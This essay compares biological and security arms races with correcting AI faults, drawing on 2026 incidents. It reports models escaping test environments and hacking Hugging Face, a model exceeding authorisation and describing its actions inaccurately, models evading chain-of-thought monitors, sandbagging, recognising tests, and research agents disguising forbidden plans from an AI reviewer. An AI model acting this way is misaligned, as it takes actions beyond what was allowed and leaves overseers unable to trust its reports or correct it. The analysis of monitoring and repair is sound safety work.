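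Endless escalation may be unusual even in nature. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) modelled three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of possible outcomes. In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) listed several ways for an arms race to end. One side may drive the other to extinction, or reach its own optimum and keep the other from doing so. Both may settle into an arrangement that suits them, as flowers and bees did. The race may also cycle.

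Dawkins and Krebs also suggested that prey should tend to stay ahead of predators, because a rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested this "life–dinner principle" with mathematical models and found that other factors easily override it. In their first model, an animal's reproductive success is proportional to how long it lives. Their formulas then simplify to

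$$\text{strength of selection}=\frac{\text{share of deaths due to the contest}}{\text{share of attacks that succeed}}$$

In the contest between a predator and its prey, prey that lose are killed by that predator, and predators that lose die of hunger. If foxes cause 10% of rabbit deaths and hunger causes 50% of fox deaths, selection is five times as strong on the foxes, even though each chase matters more to the rabbit. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so a given rabbit may seldom meet a fox.

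Effort in computer security may be similarly uneven, because a ransomware gang makes its living from attacks while a hospital has many other problems to deal with. This is only an analogy, since a hospital can decide to spend more on security before anyone attacks it.

### When the odds multiply

Suppose a day's work gives an attacker a 1% chance of finding a way through any one barrier, and each barrier needs a different method. The table shows how many days he needs on average.

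| Barriers | Has to find every method on the same day | Keeps each method and moves on to the next barrier | Has a separate team for each barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 183 |

Multiplying the odds of getting through each barrier gives the odds of getting through them all only if an attacker who fails at any barrier has to start again. Bacteria exposed to two drugs at once have to start again, because a cell that resists only one drug dies before it can pass on its mutation. A person attacking software can often get a copy and work on it on his own computer. He keeps what he learns about the first barrier, and the defender doesn't see his failures.

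We can multiply an intelligent attacker's chances of passing each barrier only if the barriers are independent and the defender stops him from saving partial progress. A cash machine that keeps a card after three wrong codes prevents this fairly well. A thief guessing a four-digit code at random has only a three in 10,000 chance of success, however patient he is.

Patience helps an attacker much more when safeguards fail intermittently. Suppose a company has two safeguards that each fail on 10% of days, independently. Both are down on 1% of days, so an attack on a random day has a 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who can see when both are down waits 100 days on average and then gets through. If he can watch 1,000 such companies, about ten are open to him on any given day.

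### An attacker who investigates first

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise a common formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it would do. Their main example applies to any attacker who can do research before acting, not just terrorists.

The attacker has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. The defender might spend everything on stopping B, since the attacker seems likely to choose the plan with the better chance of success. The next table gives the expected deaths, calculated from the paper's figures.

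| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Everything spent on B | Defence split between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, 40% of the time the attacker learns that B would fail and switches to the undefended plan A. The defender's original estimates were correct, but they left out what the attacker would learn later. In the last row, the attacker chooses A whenever both plans would work, as Brown and Cox assume.

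Brown and Cox describe the last row as the lowest risk for the defender, because the attacker does nothing if he learns that both plans would fail. That seems wrong, because the attacker calls off only attacks that would have failed anyway. His overall chance of success is 72%, compared with 60% if he can't investigate.

An attacker who reads the defender's analysis can also make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker may avoid the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are too hard. He will then choose whichever attack the experts ranked third.

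Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, made a more general comparison between defending against chance and defending against a deliberate opponent. They assumed that each unit of spending reduces harm by a constant amount, and found that a defender facing chance should concentrate spending on the sites where it does the most good, while one facing an opponent should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

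Defenders can also deter attackers who want money by making attacks unprofitable. Suppose a break-in costs a criminal $5,000 to attempt and has a 20% chance of earning $50,000, for an expected profit of $5,000. A safeguard that halves the chance of success removes the profit, even though one attempt in ten would still succeed. But a spy agency that wants a particular document may keep trying at a loss. Threats of retaliation don't work on everyone either. Keohane and Zeckhauser, in *Ecology of Terror Defense*, argue that such threats, which were central to the Cold War, can't be the main way to contain terrorists.

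### Crop refuges

Insect pests evolve, but farmers have sometimes prevented resistance for decades. Many farmers grow cotton or corn engineered to produce insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt. A field of Bt cotton exposes insects to these toxins all season, so selection for resistance is strong. To weaken it, farmers can plant a refuge, an area of ordinary plants where susceptible insects survive.

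Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, explain how this works. If resistance is recessive, an insect must inherit a resistant copy of the gene from each parent to survive on the Bt crop. The few survivors mostly mate with the far more numerous susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring have only one resistant copy, so the Bt crop kills them.

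In a simple model, one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant at the start, insects mate at random, and resistance does not otherwise reduce their fitness. Resistant copies become the majority after about 60 generations if 5% of the plants are refuge, and after about 260 if 20% are. The pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae eat cotton seeds, has five generations a year in Arizona, so the larger refuge would extend the crop's useful life from about 12 years to about 50. If a single copy is enough for full resistance, resistant copies become the majority after only six generations, even with a 20% refuge.

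The results in the three largest cotton-growing countries broadly fit this theory, according to Fabrick, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm*.

- In Arizona, most growers followed the refuge rules from 1996 to 2005, and more than a quarter of the cotton was ordinary. The pink bollworm stayed susceptible. Officials then dropped the refuges and released sterile moths to mate with any survivors, and by 2018 the insect was gone from the cotton areas of the continental United States.
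- India required refuges of at least 20%, but farmers widely ignored the rule. Researchers found resistance to the first Bt toxin in insects collected in 2008, six years after legal planting began. Resistance to cotton with two toxins was widespread by 2015.
- China had no refuge rule, and resistance began to rise. Then many farmers in the Yangtze valley switched to cheaper hybrid seed that happened to produce about 25% ordinary plants, and the insects became susceptible again.

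The countries differ in other ways too, but resistance in Indian fields involved the same two genes as in laboratory strains from the United States and China. American and Chinese insects could therefore have become resistant in much the same way, so management is a more likely explanation than genetics.

A large enough refuge can even hold back resistance that needs only one copy of a mutation. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports on such a mutation in northern China. Its frequency rose from 0.1% in 2006 to 10% in 2016 and was still 10% in 2020. The average refuge share had grown from 66% to 85% because farmers were planting less cotton for economic reasons. The researchers' simulation, which assumed that resistance harms insects on ordinary plants, reproduced the halt. If so, refuges work much as antibiotic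 stewardship does, by giving the fitness cost of resistance more time to act.

Carrière and Tabashnik looked for this effect across species. The average fitness cost was 14% where resistance had made a Bt crop less effective and 30% where it had not. But the 30% average excludes one species with no measured cost. Including that species lowers the average to 21%, and the difference between the two groups could then easily be due to chance.

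Crops with two toxins also show why barriers have to be introduced together. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) compares Australia with the United States. Australia replaced all its single-toxin Bt cotton in 2004, while its main cotton pests were still susceptible to both toxins. American farmers began planting two-toxin cotton in 2003, when some populations of a related pest already resisted the first toxin, and kept growing single-toxin cotton alongside it for eight years. The American insects could adapt to one toxin at a time and became resistant to both, while the Australian insects did not. Australia had also required 70% refuges for its single-toxin cotton, compared with as little as 4% in the United States, so the overlap can't explain all of the difference.

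Resistance is far from inevitable. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) covers 73 combinations of pest, toxin and country over 25 years. Resistance had reduced the crop's effectiveness in 26 of them, and there were early signs of resistance in another 17. In the remaining 30, the insects were as susceptible as ever.

A refuge would be useless against computer criminals. Leaving a fifth of a company's machines unpatched might draw attackers away from the others for a while, but it wouldn't make the attackers any worse at breaking into them. A refuge works by letting resistant organisms breed with susceptible ones, which dilutes the resistance. Attackers don't lose skills this way, and keeping an old exploit takes almost no effort.

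### Mixed opponents

A hardware flaw can stay the same while attackers find new ways to exploit it. After manufacturers built in a defence against Rowhammer, attackers added decoy reads to get around it, though the weakness in each memory chip had not changed. A complete repair would still end the problem, as it would for any static fault. Until then, random testing is a poor guide to the danger. The Pentium's division fault hardly ever appeared in random tests, but anyone who knew a suitable pair of numbers could trigger it every time.

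Automated attacks combine blind search with human direction. Suppose a program accepts only inputs that begin with four particular bytes, each with 256 possible values. A random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching all four. If the program checks one byte at a time, a fuzzer that keeps any input that gets further than the last can find them in at most 1,024 tries. Like a bacterium, the fuzzer doesn't plan ahead, but it can save partial progress, so the guesses needed for each byte add up instead of multiplying. If the program checks all four bytes in a single step, there is no partial progress to save.

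The people who run a fuzzer can do things it can't, such as reading a patch, pointing the fuzzer at the changed code, and combining the result with a flaw they found last year. WannaCry could not bypass its kill switch once a researcher had activated it, but a programmer could have removed the switch and released the worm again.

Static faults, evolving populations and intelligent attackers are therefore better seen as common combinations of properties than as three separate kinds. The abilities to look ahead, read the fix and respond to threats usually go together, because they all require some understanding of the defender. The ability to save partial progress varies separately, because it also depends on the defence. Bacteria can save partial progress when doctors give two drugs in turn, but not when they give both at once.

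## Which conditions for keeping up hold for AI

A trained AI model may contain faults that stay the same until someone repairs them, like the Pentium's missing table entries, and perhaps also faults that change in response to correction. Whether developers can keep up depends on much the same conditions that mattered for software, chips and medicine:

1. Serious faults enter more slowly than people remove them. Android's memory vulnerabilities declined after Google began writing more of its new code in safer languages.
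2. Faults show up in tests or small incidents before they do great harm. A mathematician noticed the Pentium's division fault before it hurt anyone, as far as is known, but Spectre gave no warning for two decades.
3. People can find the cause and check the repair on more than the case that revealed it. Intel traced the division fault to a table and filled every empty entry.
4. The repair, or a withdrawal, reaches the copies in use. WannaCry spread through machines that lacked a two-month-old patch.
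5. Opponents adapt more slowly than defenders, or someone can slow them down. Refuges helped keep the pink bollworm susceptible to Bt cotton in Arizona.
6. People can slow down change while they work through a backlog. Mozilla's slow edition of Firefox took almost nothing but security fixes for about a year.

Strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, a browser maker that updates most copies within days can find some faults late and still keep up.

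### New faults and repairs

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. If that is right, OpenAI removed more of this misbehaviour between the two versions than it added, at least of the kinds its monitors recognise. But a lower rate per task doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. If people give Astra twice as many tasks as they gave Sol, the number of incidents stays about the same.

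The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, looks like a regression. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it on 28 September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had also become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

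Incident counts don't establish whether faults are increasing either. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September 2026, but the companies were also looking harder for them. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and the Gemini break-ins that Google reported in September had happened in May.

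AI models benefit less from age than unchanged code does. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a newly trained base model usually has an entirely new set. In Bishop and Bloomfield's terms, testing time then restarts from zero for the whole system instead of a tenth of it, although developers can reuse their tests and training methods.

### Warnings before great harm

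In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). This was serious, but OpenAI could still learn from it and tighten its security. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. The company then reviewed its models' other activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions linked to its agents. Apparently there had been many small incidents, but people often missed them at the time.

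Internal testing has also given useful warnings, and it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before release. When OpenAI used another new model internally, it found that the model often kept looking for ways around the limits of its test environment, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. The new model could work on a problem for much longer than its predecessors, and this revealed a kind of misbehaviour that testers had not seen in them.

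One of the developers' best sources of warnings may be getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors in sabotage tasks. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as describing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

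These results come largely from tests where OpenAI instructed the model to hide. The company saw no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But a monitor is most useful in the rare cases when a model misbehaves, and those cases may now be harder to detect.

Astra also uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times so it can do more work between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Their forecast about competitors is still untested.

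Another problem is that a model may notice when someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks and can't tell tests apart from real work, so testers also see a rate of 2%. After more training, it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. The rate in tests falls to 0.2%, although it is still 2% for users.

Developers guard against models recognising tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) rejected any repair to their larger models that made a model more aware of tests. They also want researchers to build tests that are hard for models to recognise. Nobody knows how much of the measured improvement in current models comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

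### Finding causes and checking repairs

Nobody can yet identify the weights that made GPT-6.1 Astra exceed its authority, whereas Intel could identify the faulty entries in its table. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and to encourage the right behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A developer can correct a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning without finding the cause, much as doctors used some drugs for years before anyone knew how they worked.

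Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this kind of repair on ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They studied each failure in a small model of roughly two to seven billion weights. Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and submit the result for scoring. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

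The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the repair had closed:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{original score}}$$

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving results on only some of the benchmarks. A repair that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

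For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In almost every comparison, the repaired models behaved better in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour in conversations of up to five turns. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to others. Developers who repair only the case that revealed a fault may therefore leave much of the fault in place.

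The agents also did better than human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that they closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for people. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours for an idea but could not revise it after seeing the results. The agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best, which would raise their top score even if all the methods were equally good. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour, so a developer can afford many failed attempts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already reported that another automated agent could reduce several such failures.

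Chen and colleagues then tried the method on a much more capable model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some safety training but not most of it. After training on about 2,400 examples, the repaired model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 used the same audit to choose its best attempt, so the 65% is probably a little too high.

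The study shows that agents can reduce known, measurable failures. It doesn't show that the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it can't cover failures that nobody has written a test for. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Each test would then take much longer, and a developer who could test 150 methods in two days at 30 minutes each might manage only a handful.

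Sampling also has the limit that Butler and Finelli found for aircraft software. If a repaired model passes 1,000 audits without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes another danger in letting AI do safety research. Some of this research has no clear test of success, so people must judge whether an argument or experiment is convincing. AI systems could make the same mistakes throughout such work, and people and other AI systems might not notice. Developers would then trust a repair that had failed, even if no model had tried to sabotage the work. This danger is a conjecture, but Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge.

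Developers can find the cause of a fault more easily when it is in the software around a model than when it is in the model itself. Before restarting training in October, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found misconfigured services and previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, and the company then repaired these faults, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A sound patch removes ordinary defects like these, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to look for other ways out.

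### Reaching every copy

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it almost at once. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted access to it (OpenAI, 2026). No customer had to install anything, whereas installation by customers was the slowest step in the WannaCry case.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly but may be unable to repair it without making it less useful. In June 2026, Anthropic's hosted model Claude Fable 5 went offline for at least a week. The Trump administration said the model could return once Anthropic fixed a jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model past its safeguards. The commentary *AI #173* argues that no such fix was possible, because a model that is good at writing secure code also has the knowledge needed for attacks. If so, Anthropic could protect against this misuse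 only by making the model less useful for legitimate programming. The commentary gives one side of a dispute.

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one. This is worse than the case of the unpatched Windows computers in English hospitals, because their owners wanted to be protected, while someone who uses a model to do harm has no reason to install a safer version. Chen and colleagues could repair their small models because the weights were public, but other people can retrain the same models in ways that undo a repair. Stolen weights create the same problem, which helps explain why Anthropic is using part of its current delay to make its weights harder to steal.

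Even hosted models depend on other people's software. One of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI's agents found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying bug in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version at the time. Users therefore went without the fix for months.

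### Three kinds of opponent

People who try to get around a model's safeguards are intelligent attackers, like those who write exploits. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol. The company also reports that it reruns old attacks to make sure they no longer work, and it can make the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk. Every attempt on a hosted model goes through the company's servers, so attackers can't work on it unobserved. If the weights are released, attackers can work in private and keep whatever progress they make. OpenAI's own tests don't show how long Astra's safeguards would hold against determined outsiders.

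The model itself may also make correction harder, and how much harder depends on the kind of failure. Some failures are ordinary defects, such as the configuration error that one of OpenAI's research models used in September to get limited internet access. That error stayed the same until people fixed it.

Other failures may come from selection in training. If training rewards a model for completing tasks, it can strengthen any behaviour that helps complete them, including going beyond what the user allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra became more thorough and less likely to stay within limits at the same time, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. This can happen without the model planning or wanting anything, just as bacteria become resistant without planning to.

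Selection could also make misbehaviour less visible. Suppose that out of 100 cases of misbehaviour, a monitor can easily detect 99 and one is hidden. If training against what the monitor detects removes 95% of the visible cases but not the hidden one, about six cases remain. The model behaves far better than before, but the hidden case now makes up about 17% of its misbehaviour instead of 1%. Astra's results show a similar pattern, with fewer serious flags and reasoning that is harder to monitor. Selection is one possible explanation, and Astra's new design is another.

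If a developer keeps choosing models by their results on a test, those results gradually become less informative. Developers could slow this by keeping some of their tests out of training and model selection, much as doctors hold back a new antibiotic. Chen and colleagues held back Petri in their main experiments, using it neither to train the small models nor to choose the best method.

The hardest system to keep up with would be one that responds to attempts to correct it. It might recognise a test, predict how its developers would react to a bad result and behave well until the test was over. In OpenAI's tests, Astra showed some of the necessary abilities when told to use them, but the tests don't show that it hides its behaviour on its own initiative to avoid retraining.

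Chen and colleagues found weaker but less artificial evidence when they checked their agents for cheating. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that approved its work. None of these attempts became a method that the researchers reported. The agents were trying to get a better score, not to protect themselves from correction, but some did try to mislead the reviewer. The check would have missed any agent that hid its cheating well enough.

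An AI failure can therefore resemble any of the three opponents, or several at once. Developers have clearly encountered ordinary defects. Selection in training is a plausible explanation for some recent failures, although nobody has shown how much it contributed to them. A model that persistently works against its own correction is still a conjecture, but good test results can't rule it out, because such a model would produce them too.

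### Pausing to catch up

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in parts of its research systems. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research.

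After the September incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. It tested its defences, repaired the weaknesses it found, and restarted on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

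Anthropic slowed down without a known incident. In September, its chief executive called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first long stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay could last longer if the safety work goes slowly. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

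A pause in changes stops new faults from entering, but people keep finding old ones. In the earlier queue example, the backlog peaked at about 120 known faults, with about 300 others still undiscovered. If the programmers had added nothing for the next six weeks, the team could have repaired 72 faults, but people would have found about 64 more, so the backlog would have fallen only to about 112. With twice as many people doing repairs, it would have fallen to about 40.

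What a company's staff do during a pause therefore matters. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This should speed up repairs and slow new development, but nobody outside the company can tell how large its backlog is or whether six weeks is long enough.

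Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a serious fault takes an average of 60 days of testing to find, a 14-day wait has about a 21% chance of revealing it, while a 60- to 90-day wait has a 63% to 78% chance.

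These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks, even at considerable cost. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after its announcement, so investors don't always punish a delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence. The companies chose when to stop and restart, and most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. It is unclear whether a company would keep waiting if a competitor moved ahead. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman have proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but in November these were still proposals.

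### How AI compares on each condition

In the table, "unknown" means that the available measurements could fit either answer.

| Condition | Precedent | AI evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults enter more slowly than people remove them | Android's memory errors fell as new code became safer | Fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol, then a regression in GPT-6.1 Astra; no count of latent faults | Unknown |
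| Faults show before great harm | The Pentium fault did, but Spectre stayed hidden for two decades | Internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI missed early signals in July and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor | Partly |
| People can find causes and check repairs beyond the test | Intel could check every entry in its table | Agents reduced ten known failures, and the gains carried over to new tests; causes inside models usually remain unknown, and rare or slow failures are mostly untested | Partly |
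| Repairs or withdrawals reach the copies in use | Browsers update themselves, but many hospitals had not patched before WannaCry | Companies can switch off models they host but can't recall released weights | Holds for hosted models, fails for released weights |
| Opponents adapt more slowly or can be slowed | Refuges delayed resistance in insects | Better resistance to jailbreaks by OpenAI's own account; Astra can evade monitors when told to, but whether models resist correction unprompted is conjecture | Unknown |
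| Change can slow while a backlog clears | Firefox's slow edition took almost only security fixes | Several pauses of weeks in 2026, all voluntary, with no public measure of what remained to be fixed | Partly |

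## The dispute over correcting AI through deployment

People who have followed the same incidents disagree about whether developers can make AI safe by releasing it and repairing what goes wrong. OpenAI thinks releasing models in stages helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, think one failure could kill everyone, which would make repair impossible. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, think correction can work if companies slow down.

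### The case for learning from use

The optimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People made earlier complex technologies tolerable by using them and repairing their faults.
2. AI faults will mostly appear first in incidents that people can survive.
3. AI also speeds up finding and fixing faults.
4. Correction can therefore keep pace.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world, so it at first held back GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and wants to learn from each how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Deployment can stop short of a public release. OpenAI may give a risky model only to trusted users, or keep the model private and release tools the model has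 developed.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that this approach favours releasing a model unless there is indisputable evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, a fault with as little advance warning as Spectre would not stop a release.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give different reasons for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, but think the danger depends on how much power AI systems acquire. Companies can limit that power with ordinary engineering, for example by giving a system access only to what its task requires, or by adding circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They also expect badly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business.

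In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) advised policymakers to react quickly to effects that nobody could foresee instead of trying to prevent all harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described alignment, or making a model behave as people intend, as only one part of the defences against AI risks. They want more effort put into helping society withstand and recover from harm. Their optimism therefore relies less on repairing models than OpenAI's does.

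### The case that one failure is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They compare the problem to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers can send new software to a distant probe while its radio works, but they can't replace a broken part. Some reactors can run out of control in seconds, before the operators know what is wrong. In computer security, an intelligent opponent looks for the one case the designers overlooked.

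Their argument also has three premises:

1. Some failures leave no chance to repair anything.
2. Fixes made on weaker systems may not work on stronger ones.
3. Computer security shows that defenders lose to capable opponents.

The second premise concerns what developers can observe as well as size. A weak model can't overpower its developers, so nobody can observe what it would do if it were able to. The developers would therefore find out whether their repair works only once a failure would be too dangerous.

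Kraus (2025) considers the argument's foundations unsettled in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists other critiques, including *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. The complaint in that title has some force, because if the first clear sign of danger may also be the last, years of harmless incidents hardly count against the theory. But a theory that is hard to test can still be true, and researchers can test parts of this one, such as whether repairs to one model also work on a more capable one.

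The probe comparison is weaker for today's models. Companies release new ones every few months and can switch off the copies they host, whereas a space agency can't bring a probe back. The comparison would fit much better if a failure could prevent people from switching the system off.

### Slowing down enough to keep up

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The 1,171 people who had signed by late July included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, although CNN presented the letter as a call for the slowdown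 itself in Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Some of them had doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

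In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons, that AI was now speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access much like an employee's.
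- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing helps only if safety work slows less than the rest. In the earlier model of attackers and defenders, doubling every rate left the number of exploits per vulnerability unchanged, and halving every rate would do the same. Amodei answers that current models already offer plenty to study, so researchers can make progress without waiting for stronger ones. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) among his uses for the extra time.

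Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He expects the evaluators to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic, because they will sit beside employees who are paid much more. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Amodei does want governments to require evaluators at other companies, so the two disagree more about who should shape the rules than about whether to regulate.

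A slowdown by one company may also achieve little. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, doubts that Amodei's measures match the risk, and cites Anthropic's earlier view that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab is ahead. Governments were not keen to coordinate a slowdown. President Trump rejected one, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

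### Repair often needed a regulator

Computer security is the only precedent discussed here that Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents both use. The comparisons with antibiotics and chips are our own.

Software offers good support for the premise that people made earlier technologies tolerable by repairing them. Android's memory vulnerabilities fell sharply after Google changed how it wrote new code. Antibiotics offer less support, since resistant *Klebsiella* infections rose in Europe even as new drugs became available.

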